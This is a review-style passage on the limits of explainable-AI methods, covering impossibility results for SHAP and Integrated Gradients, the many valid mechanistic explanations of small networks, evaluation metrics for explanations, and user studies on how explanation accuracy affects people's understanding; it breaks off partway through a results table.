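### Exact attributions that tell readers little about the model

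An exact attribution can still leave the reader unable to predict the model's output. Under the lender's threshold rule, someone who earns 500,000 gets the same attribution, +0.5, as someone who earns 50,100. If each earned 200 less, only the second person would lose the loan.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They consider a user who wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near some input, for example whether the score rises or falls with income, and who sees only the attributions. They make the following assumptions:

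- The method is complete, so the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline cases.
- The method is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.
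- Some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues then consider the worst case over all models that fit the description. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly sticks with the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly switches to the second. The theorem is

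$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

A model with one feature is enough to see how the proof works. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, so that completeness fixes the attribution for income at +0.1. In one model the score rises with income around this applicant, and in another it falls. To keep the average at 0.5 in both, one only has to adjust the scores of people with very different incomes. Both models then give the applicant +0.1, and nobody can tell from this number whether earning more would help. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.)

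So a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

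The worst case in the proof may be rare in real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the five tabular data sets. On the three image data sets, every method did about as well as guessing.

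SHAP is still accurate under these results, since it correctly divides the difference between a prediction and the average among the features, but people use its answer for a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can shift the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the features do. Around 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives five runs.

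Later work both extends and softens the theorem. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assume that a user knows the type of model and one prediction before seeing an explanation. The explanation rules out every model that would have received a different explanation. They call it informative if the remaining models allow fewer combinations of predictions on a random sample of other cases. By this standard, SHAP explanations of decision trees are uninformative if the trees can have any depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and so are counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would get a different decision. Seeing several explanations instead of one does not make them informative.

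All of these methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that a tree has limited depth or that there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that the model would have approved an income of 52,000. If the score can change arbitrarily fast, the model might still reject 52,001. If the applicant also knows a limit on how fast the score can change, and that 52,000 passes by a clear margin, they can conclude that nearby incomes pass too. Günther and colleagues suggest giving people such information along with the explanation. Their standard for calling an explanation informative is low, though, because an explanation that rules out a few possibilities in theory may still be no use to a person.

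### Stable explanations and useful advice

Many people who receive an explanation want to know what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call such a change recourse. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be stable. They assume that a person can change their features by at most a distance δ, and that their satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards a satisfactory change whenever one is within reach. It is stable if it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps between neighbouring inputs. Such a model exists for every measure of satisfaction that fits the assumption.

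The function *f(x)* = *x*² shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a person can move *x* by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Moving right by 2 raises it by 4*x* + 4, which is enough if *x* is at least −0.75. Moving left by 2 is enough if *x* is at most 0.75. The attribution therefore has to be negative below −0.75, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.75, where only moving right works. If it is continuous, it must be zero at some point in between, where moving in either direction would work but the attribution indicates neither.

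Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem with an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the two are equally bright, the user could get the picture accepted by making the background either darker or lighter. For one such picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps that gave the user no usable advice.

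The lender's threshold does not have this problem, even though its attributions jump. The lender could tell applicants how much more income they need, which is 100 for someone who earns 49,900 and falls smoothly to zero at the threshold. Fokkema and colleagues prove that such advice is always possible if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted. The same model may therefore have a stable explanation for one purpose but not for another.

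When recourse and stability conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability, because the person needs recourse. They warn against dismissing jumps in the advice as rare, because everyone near a jump has a close neighbour who gets very different advice. A more attractive solution is to list all the changes that would work. Two people on either side of a jump would then see nearly the same options instead of opposite advice.

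### Stability at the expense of accuracy

Smoothing explanations also makes them more stable, but less accurate. Suppose the lender averages the attributions over all incomes within 1,000 of the applicant's. For someone who earns 49,900, this covers incomes from 48,900 to 50,900, of which 45% are above the threshold. The average is 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.55 × 0.5 = −0.05. For someone who earns 50,100, it is +0.05. Smoothing nearly removes the jump between the two attributions, but they no longer show that income decided both cases.

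Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, study this trade-off in general. They prove that the stability of explanations depends on the stability of the model, so a model that responds smoothly to small changes already has stable explanations. For other models, they prove that blending the model's behaviour over neighbouring inputs always makes explanations more stable. They argue that this blending can also make explanations less accurate, and prove it for SmoothGrad. Experiments with six explanation methods and four network designs supported their conclusions.

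This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, who found that averaging made gradient explanations both more stable and more accurate, but the studies don't all measure accuracy in the same way. Yeh and colleagues tested how well an explanation predicts the effect of sizeable changes to the input. Averaging gradients over nearby inputs can predict these effects better than a single gradient, which describes only tiny changes. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* measures how closely the smoothed explanation matches the original gradient. By that measure, heavier smoothing lowers accuracy, although it makes explanations vary less with the choice of training data. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) traces grainy gradient images to the network's reliance on fine detail, and describes SmoothGrad as explaining a smoother substitute for the network.

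Results from Tan and Tian and from Günther and colleagues both support smoothing the model instead, but this works only where people are free to change the model. A lender whose policy sets a hard limit at 50,000 can't replace it with a gradual slope to make the explanations more stable.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover accurate ones, because different methods should then agree on some common themes. This is plausible only if the variation between explanations comes from the method rather than the model.

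### Several mechanisms for one network

The explanations discussed so far identify which inputs matter, whereas mechanistic interpretability aims to find the steps by which a network computes its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has just one correct account of these steps. They used networks small enough to search through the possible explanations systematically.

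One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies for finding a mechanism. For the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations. For the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons' values and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts.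 Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places. Most of these explanations contradict each other, and the usual criteria don't favor any one of them.

The test for circuits is fairly weak, since a part that can compute XOR alone may not be the part the full network relies on. The second strategy intervenes on the working network, so its failure to single out one explanation is more troubling. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks, though they see no proof that the problem disappears with size.

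Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) extend the result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The second strategy needs a map that translates the network's internal values into the steps of the algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps perfectly matched untrained language models, whose weights were random, to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were at home, and Ben gave the book to". Allowing only linear maps prevents such empty matches, but the explanation then depends on networks storing information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so.

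Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each of them lets people predict or control the network. They also cite psychological research reporting that people prefer one coherent account and find incompatible ones unsatisfying, so having several explanations may be a bigger problem for understanding than for control. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes to count two explanations as the same if the networks that could implement them are the same, which would reduce the number of distinct explanations. Small changes to the examples used in the search can also lead to quite different circuits, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees of stability. More encouragingly, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that separately trained models with the same behaviour can arrive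 at the same compact mechanism, in four settings of increasing complexity.

That paper proposes basing mechanistic explanations on whatever such models share, much as implementation invariance requires for attributions. But models with the same behaviour don't always share a mechanism. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two systems that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. One looks up a stored answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single rule to all pairs. They give the same answers with the same confidence, so implementation invariance would require the same explanation for both, which would hide the difference in mechanism. An engineer who wants to correct a single wrong answer needs to know which system produced it, because changing one stored answer can leave the others alone, while changing the rule affects many answers at once.

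## Computed scores of consistency and accuracy without human readers

Proofs can show that an explanation method may fail, but not how often it fails on a particular model. Researchers usually measure this with a score, which a computer can calculate for thousands of explanations without human readers. Honegger chose this approach in 2018 because the usual alternative, showing people several explanations of a prediction and asking which is best, was slow, expensive and tedious.

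*Unifying VXAI* (2025) found more than 400 scores, according to Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The review notes that few of them come with a clear threshold for what counts as good. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), most scores for feature attributions give only a rough comparison of methods, because nobody knows the true attributions.

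### Deleting features and measuring overlap

A deletion score tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest affect the model's prediction. A program removes the features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and records how soon the prediction changes. Many versions also remove features starting with the lowest ranked, which should leave the prediction unchanged for longer. An overlap score measures how much of the attribution falls on features that are supposed to matter, such as the pixels inside a hand-drawn outline of an object.

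One deletion score, the Decaying Degradation Score, combines both orders of removal:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Bigl(1 - \tfrac{i-1}{n}\Bigr)^3$$

*n* is the number of steps. *L*ᵢ is 1 if the model still makes its original prediction after *i* removals from the bottom, and 0 otherwise. *M*ᵢ is defined the same way for removals from the top. The weight *w*ᵢ decreases with each step, so early removals count most.

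Suppose a classifier labels a photo "bird". The four quarters of the photo show a bird, sky, a branch and leaves, but the classifier responds only to the sky. One explanation gives 60% of the attribution to the sky, 20% to the bird, 15% to the branch and 5% to the leaves. Another gives 60% to the bird, 20% to the branch, 15% to the leaves and 5% to the sky.

| Explanation | Overlap with the bird | Deletion score |
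|---|---|---|
| Mostly the sky | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| Mostly the bird | 0.60 | −1.55 |

The first explanation is accurate. Removing the sky changes the prediction at once, while removing the other three quarters changes nothing, so the deletion score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. The overlap score favours the inaccurate explanation because the outline shows where the bird is, not what the classifier used. Overlap with human annotations measures plausibility, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that overlap scores can penalise accurate explanations whenever a classifier relies on an object's surroundings.

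Deletion scores have a different weakness. A photo with a grey hole in it is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model may change its prediction because of the hole rather than because of what was removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, adds that the results depend on what fills the gap, how large the removed pieces are, and whether the score tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

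Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by removing the top-ranked features from the data and retraining the model, so that its training data would have the same gaps as the test inputs. Several attribution methods then did little better than random rankings, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. But retraining produces a new model, which may rely on different features from the original.

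Beating a random ranking may also be too easy. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that a method should have to beat the best trivial rule. For example, photographers often put their subject in the middle, so a method that always highlights the centre of the image can get a respectable overlap score without using the model.

### Honegger's comparison of LIME and SHAP

Honegger measured consistency instead, by counting how often LIME and SHAP met the three axioms of identity, separability and stability. The first data set contained the sale prices of more than 21,000 homes in and around Seattle, with 16 features for each. The model used 100 boosted trees and explained 89% of the variation in prices.

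The second data set contained a year of hourly measurements from 100 machines, and the task was to predict which of four components, if any, would fail. Honegger explained two models, a set of boosted trees and a small neural network. A third model, a network with a memory for sequences, made the best predictions, but its design made any explanation method very difficult to apply.

| Model and test cases | Measure | LIME | SHAP |
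|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, boosted trees (5,355 homes) | Identity met | 0% | 100% |
| | Separability violations, in 28.7 million comparisons | 134 | 28 |
| | Stability violations | 4 | 0 |
| | Mean rank correlation between similarity of inputs and of explanations | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Machine failures, boosted trees (218,115 records) | Identity met | 0% | 100% |
| | Separability violations | 22,163 | 312 |
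| | Stability violations | 164 | 316 |
| Machine failures, neural network (5,456 records) | Identity met | 0% | 100% |
| | Separability violations | 0 | 0 |
| | Stability violations | 26 | 2 |

The identity result contains little information. Honegger did not fix LIME's random seed, so every explanation failed for the same reason. The score also doesn't show how much two explanations of the same house differed, because a tiny change in one number counts as much as a completely different list of features.

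LIME's 22,163 separability violations are 10.2% of the machine records. (Honegger reports more than 11%, having divided them by the number of records that passed.) But identical explanations for different records can be correct, as with the two card transactions in rain and sunshine. Boosted trees only check whether each feature is above or below certain thresholds, so they treat two records identically if both fall on the same side of every threshold. Neural networks usually respond to small differences, which may be why neither method produced duplicates for the network. Honegger suspects that duplicates become more common as the number of explanations grows, but the model and the sample size changed together, so their effects can't be separated in this test.

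Stability gives the most informative comparison. For the average house, the correlation was clearly higher with SHAP than with LIME, and the lowest value for any house was 0.17 with SHAP and −0.01 with LIME. The machine data are less clear, because with boosted trees LIME had about half as many violations as SHAP. Honegger still rated SHAP as more stable because its explanations formed better clusters for all four kinds of failure, while LIME did better only on the far more common records without a failure. This preference is sensible, since people mostly want failures explained, but which method ranks as more stable depends on how one weights the cases.

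The result can also depend on the algorithm that clusters the explanations. For one kind of failure in the neural network, LIME's explanations matched the predicted class with a similarity of 0.94 under one algorithm and 0.53 under another. SHAP's scores were the same under both.

The time needed to compute SHAP explanations depended on the model. For boosted trees, a specialised algorithm produced more than 200,000 explanations in seconds. For the neural network, Honegger had to use a general-purpose version that took over five minutes per explanation, while LIME took several seconds. The last test therefore used only about 5,000 records, and explaining them still took more than two weeks on three virtual machines.

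### Does a higher consistency score mean easier explanations?

Honegger concluded that SHAP's explanations should generally be more accurate than LIME's and easier for people to understand. No readers took part in the test, which Honegger lists as a limitation, adding that a study with people is necessary to confirm the approach fully. As support, the thesis cites a user study by Lundberg and Lee that also favoured SHAP. This support is weak, because a random ranking of two methods would agree with the user study half the time.

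The conclusion about accuracy is also doubtful. Honegger argues that a method that explains the same prediction differently each time cannot be accurate. Even if this is right, it counts only against LIME. It doesn't show that SHAP is accurate, because none of the three scores measures whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. For example, the method mentioned earlier that merely copies a house's features would have a rank correlation close to 1, far above SHAP's 0.70.

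*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects measured when researchers changed each feature directly. SHAP's estimates of the features' importance correlated only modestly with the measured effects, at 0.26 in a linear version of the test and 0.28 in a version with a neural network. Its attributions did not reliably indicate the direction of the effects in either version. This setting is very different from house prices, but it shows that a method with strong mathematical guarantees of consistency can still be a poor guide to what happens when a feature changes.

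### Do accuracy scores measure accuracy?

Deletion scores and similar measures at least involve the model's behaviour, but they often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular accuracy scores correlate only weakly with each other, and that the method that ranks highest on one score often ranks lowest on another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite several studies that found many widely used scores unreliable.

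Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any of the scores is wrong, because Shanklin and colleagues trace it to differences in what an explanation is taken to mean, which changes to the input are considered, and how the results are combined. Testing whether a score measures accuracy requires explanations whose accuracy is known in advance.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) created such explanations for language models by altering a model's knowledge in two ways, so that both versions would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version might be altered to identify the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and the other to identify her as a lawyer. Both would answer that she is not a singer, but "Rihanna is a researcher" is an accurate explanation only for the first. A good metric should score the accurate explanation higher, which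 guessing would do half the time.

Researchers tested seven scores on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that take several steps. No score was significantly better than guessing at picking the accurate explanation on every task with both models. The most reliable score measures whether a model's answer stays the same when the reasoning written before it is reworded. Its accuracy was above 50% in all eight combinations of task and model, but significantly so in only five. Another score measures whether the answer changes when the written reasoning is replaced with dots. On the fact-checking task, it picked the accurate explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% of the time for Gemma. Tests on larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed no clear trend.

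Some of the worst results are partly due to how ties are counted. Two of the scores picked the accurate explanation less than 8% of the time, far below chance. But these scores can take only a few values, so the two explanations will often tie, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. When they replaced yes-or-no versions of four other scores with graded ones, the results improved on every task, in one case from 1% to 82%.

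The test also depends on whether the changes to the model's knowledge worked. On the analogy task, the altered models assigned the accurate explanation a higher probability than the inaccurate one less than half the time, so those results are weak evidence about the scores. On the fact-checking task, the changes nearly always worked, so the gap between 82% and 28% is hard to attribute to failed changes. A score that works for one model may not work for another.

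### Making explanations more plausible

Some researchers use overlap as a training target. In explanation-guided learning, they train a model so that its explanations point to the evidence people consider relevant, hoping the model will then use that evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this training changes the model or only its explanations.

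They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photos and trained models to recognise the garment. In most of the data sets they also planted a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Other shortcuts were the type of background and a tint over the whole image. At test time they assigned the shortcuts at random, so a model that relied on them would make more mistakes.

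Two of the training methods either penalised attributions that fell outside the garment or pulled them towards its outline. These methods raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved predictive accuracy on the test images by at most 1.6 points. Another method did not use the attributions and instead added training images that showed only the garment. It improved predictive accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in the overlap between the attributions and the garment. Training could therefore make a model's explanations much more plausible while hardly changing its behaviour.

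Dembinsky and colleagues then measured explanation accuracy with the Decaying Degradation Score, using six explanation methods that included LIME and SHAP. The score did not reliably rise with either plausibility or predictive accuracy. When the background indicated the correct answer in 95% of the training images, training on garments alone made the model rely more on the garment and predict better, but the score fell for all six methods. When a coloured square indicated the correct answer equally often, a combination of training methods increased predictive accuracy, overlap and reliance on the garment, but the score fell again.

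In the second case, they think the explanations had moved further towards the garment than the model had. Before this training, explanations could score well by pointing to the coloured square, because the model used it. This interpretation is plausible, but it relies on a deletion score, and Dembinsky and colleagues themselves question whether such scores measure the right kind of accuracy. The gap between overlap and behaviour is stronger evidence, because they could also test the models on images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut.

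*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct trade-off between accuracy and plausibility. To explain classifiers that process images and text together, the researchers pass a classifier's internal representation of an input to a small language model, which writes an explanation. The basic version of this language model only learns to imitate explanations that people wrote or checked. CAuSE adds training that encourages the explanation to lead to the classifier's own prediction, even after the researchers alter the classifier's internal values.

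They tested both versions with four classifiers on three tasks: judging whether a picture supports a statement, detecting hateful memes, and answering questions about pictures. To measure accuracy, they altered the internal representation so that the classifier changed its prediction, then checked whether the explanation system switched to the same new prediction. To measure plausibility, they compared the wording with the reference explanations. CAuSE scored higher on accuracy in all 12 combinations of classifier and task. On the simplest measure of shared wording, it scored lower in 11 and tied in one. It scored at most 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 for the first two tasks, but 0.08 to 0.42 lower for questions about pictures.

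These scores don't test whether the stated reason is correct. In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether there was a storm in a picture. The basic writer produced "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", while CAuSE produced "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues count the second explanation as accurate because it contains the classifier's answer, and suggest that the classifier may have relied on the lack of colour. A simple way to check would have been to show the classifier the same scene in colour.

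The plausibility score is also crude. For a meme that the classifier wrongly called offensive, the basic version produced "not offensive because not offensive". This scored as more plausible than CAuSE's explanation because it was closer to a shortened reference text. Two annotators who rated 150 explanations from one to five saw little difference between the versions. CAuSE averaged 2.49 for how well an explanation justified the classifier's prediction and 2.79 for fluency, while the basic version averaged 2.29 and 3.09. The scores do show a trade-off, but they are weak evidence about whether accurate explanations are harder to understand.

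### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers can score explanations more reliably by building data for which they know what the model responds to. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between knowing which features determine the correct answer in the data and knowing which features influence the model's prediction. Only the second kind of knowledge can show whether an explanation is accurate, since a model may have learnt a shortcut.

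Hesse and colleagues generated images of artificial birds from parts such as beaks and wings. To measure how much a wing matters, they generated the same bird without it and recorded how far the model's output fell. This leaves no hole in the image, so the change in output is more likely to reflect the missing wing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

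Even this approach assumes a particular definition of importance. Suppose a model can recognise a species by either its beak or its wings. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so the test gives both an importance of zero. Shapley values would give each half the credit, which the test would mark as an error. If a model uses only the wings, the two definitions agree, and a method that credits the beak is wrong. Researchers can establish this without asking anyone to read the explanation, but not whether a method that credits the wings helps anyone understand the model.

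## Experiments that change how accurate an explanation is

The most direct way to test whether accuracy helps readers is to vary only the accuracy of an explanation and measure what people learn. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with four levels of accuracy in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Earlier experiments mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, and used tasks such as recognising birds, where people can judge an answer without any explanation.

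### Four levels of accuracy

To make prior knowledge useless, Baer and colleagues showed people jagged curves of 200 points with unlabeled axes and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each curve in Class A or Class B. Each curve was a random walk, in which every point is a small random step up or down from the one before. The researchers added a peak to each Class A curve and a valley to each Class B curve, 30 points wide and at a random position. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

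The explanation was a heatmap over the curve, and it looked like the output of a feature attribution method. In the most accurate version, the highlighted region matched the 30 points of the added shape, apart from noise that the researchers added to every heatmap for realism. For the other versions, they shifted the region left or right at random until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added shape. At 70%, for example, the heatmap covered 21 of the shape's 30 points and 9 points outside it. The colours and general look stayed the same.

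These percentages are overlap scores. Overlap measures accuracy here because the researchers built the data and know what determined each classification. Even a perfect heatmap only showed people where to look, and they still had to work out that a peak meant Class A and a valley meant Class B.

The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one level of accuracy. Participants first predicted the class of 20 curves and saw the correct answer after each one. They then predicted another 20 without feedback, and the share they got right was their forward simulation score. Guessing would score .50 on average.

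| Accuracy of the heatmaps | Participants | Mean score | Standard deviation | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

A score of .690 means about 14 correct predictions out of 20, and .525 means between 10 and 11.

Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues chose five comparisons between these groups and decided that a drop of .10, or two more mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. For each comparison, they tested whether the less accurate heatmaps lowered the score at all, and whether they could rule out a drop of .10 or more. They call a drop meaningful if it is statistically significant and could be .10 or more.

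| Comparison | Change in mean score | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | Undecided |
| 70% against 100% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | No meaningful difference |

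The comparison between 85% and 100% accuracy is inconclusive because scores varied too much within both groups for about 50 people in each to be enough. The best estimate is a loss of slightly more than one correct prediction in 20, with a confidence interval from a loss of three to a tiny gain. The result therefore doesn't show that explanations can lose 15% of their accuracy without harm.

### A threshold or a steady decline?

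Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% accuracy, below which further losses of accuracy make no difference. Their best evidence is the distribution of individual scores. The group with fully accurate heatmaps split in two: 23 of the 51 participants scored .80 or more, and many of the others scored close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above .75. So inaccurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to do the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

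The averages alone would fit a steady decline just as well. The mean fell by .066 from 100% to 85% and by .081 from 85% to 70%, which is close to a straight line. It then almost stopped falling, but at .544 it was already close to the level of guessing. Baer and colleagues suggest testing more levels between 70% and 100%. An easier task would also help, because scores at 70% would be further above guessing, so any further drop at 55% could be seen.

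It is a little surprising that shifting the heatmap by 30% lowered scores so much, because someone who already knew the rule could probably have recognised many of the peaks and valleys from the 21 points that the heatmap still covered. This suggests that the inaccurate heatmaps mostly kept people from discovering the rule. The training results fit this explanation. The group with fully accurate heatmaps had a running average reliably above guessing from the seventh curve onwards, while the other three groups never did during training. Researchers could test this explanation by telling some participants the rule and measuring how much the shifted heatmaps still lower their scores.

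### Accurate predictions and wrong rules

Fully accurate heatmaps were not enough for most people, since 28 of the 51 participants who saw them scored below .80. Baer and colleagues cannot say why, but when they asked everyone after the test what pattern the AI used, six people in this group described only the heatmap, not the shape of the curve. They may have understood that the coloured area mattered without realising that they had to look at the line underneath it.

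Other participants predicted well but could not explain how. At 100% accuracy, 23 people scored .80 or more, of whom 12 stated the correct rule, 9 gave a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Fewer people stated the rule but predicted badly, with only 2 of the 14 who stated it scoring below .80. The two measures agreed less often at 85% accuracy, where 17 people stated the rule but only 8 of them scored .80 or more.

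Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured people's ability to state the rule. A shape in an abstract curve is hard to describe, and the researchers could count a brief mention of "peaks" as correct even if the person had understood little else. The mismatch also makes the effect of mild inaccuracy less clear. Explanations that were 85% accurate looked somewhat worse than fully accurate ones when measured by forward simulation, but no worse when measured by people's ability to state the rule.

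Participants' own opinions did not predict either measure well. In the group with fully accurate heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% agreed, although only 2 of the 48 people could state the rule and the average score was close to guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated with forward simulation scores at .28 to .43 when the heatmaps were fully accurate, and mostly close to zero otherwise. Even with fully accurate heatmaps, the correlations nearly vanished among people who scored below .80. These are exploratory results from small groups, but they support Rüping's old objection to asking people whether they understand a model.

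### How far the result extends

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor explanation is better or worse than none. The 70% and 55% heatmaps may have been useless, or they may have made people perform worse by drawing attention to the wrong part of the curve. A group that saw only the curves would have settled this.

The researchers also didn't use a real model. They decided each classification when they generated the curve and presented it as the AI's decision. This let them set the explanations' accuracy exactly, but it also meant that the AI was never wrong, so an explanation that was accurate about the AI was also accurate about the task. When a real model has learnt a shortcut, such as the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", an accurate explanation describes something that makes no sense for the task. Readers might find such an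 explanation harder to learn from, and Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the model and of the explanation separately to test this.

Finally, the heatmaps were wrong only by highlighting a region slightly to the side of the right one. Real attribution methods can also scatter importance over many features, leave out one of several causes, or get the direction of an effect wrong. A 70% overlap in this task does not correspond to any particular deletion score, so nobody can use the result to set a minimum score for LIME or SHAP.

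### Right and wrong explanations of an AI's advice

Other experiments have compared how correct and incorrect explanations affect people solving a task with an AI's help. They measured joint performance, which is how often the person gave the correct answer after seeing the AI's advice. People can do well on this measure without understanding the model, for instance because an explanation makes good advice more convincing.

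In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with advice from an image classifier. Each person saw 12 birds, which the researchers chose so that the advice was right for six. As an explanation, some participants received a description of features such as a yellow belly or a grey head, and others saw the three most similar photos from the training data. The researchers counted an explanation as right if the description fitted the species the classifier had predicted, or if all three photos showed that species.

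The 53 less experienced participants did better with correct explanations. They identified 48.8% of the birds with correct descriptions and 42.9% with incorrect ones. With photos, the figures were 49.3% and 36.7%. The better results roughly match the classifier's own 50% accuracy, so these participants might have done as well by always accepting its advice.

Right photos also did harm among the 83 experts. Morrison and colleagues looked at cases where an expert's first answer was correct and the classifier's advice was wrong. Experts kept their correct answer 57% of the time when the photos did not fit the advice, but only 29% of the time when they did. Three matching photos of the predicted species made a wrong prediction look well supported. Right photos also made these experts somewhat more likely to accept good advice, so the photos seem to have worked mainly by making the advice more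 persuasive.

It is also unclear whether the wrong explanations were inaccurate about the classifier. In one case, the classifier mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and the explanation counted as wrong because all three photos in it showed Tennessee warblers. But the researchers had selected the photos by comparing features that a neural network extracts from images, so the mismatch may have correctly indicated that something had gone wrong. A reader who noticed it would have had good reason to doubt the advice.

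In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) kept the advice correct, so that only the explanations could mislead. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, and then another six alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The wrong ones pointed to features visible in the photo but linked them to the wrong style.

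| Help during the main task | Correct in the main task | Correct afterwards, without help | Change from the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
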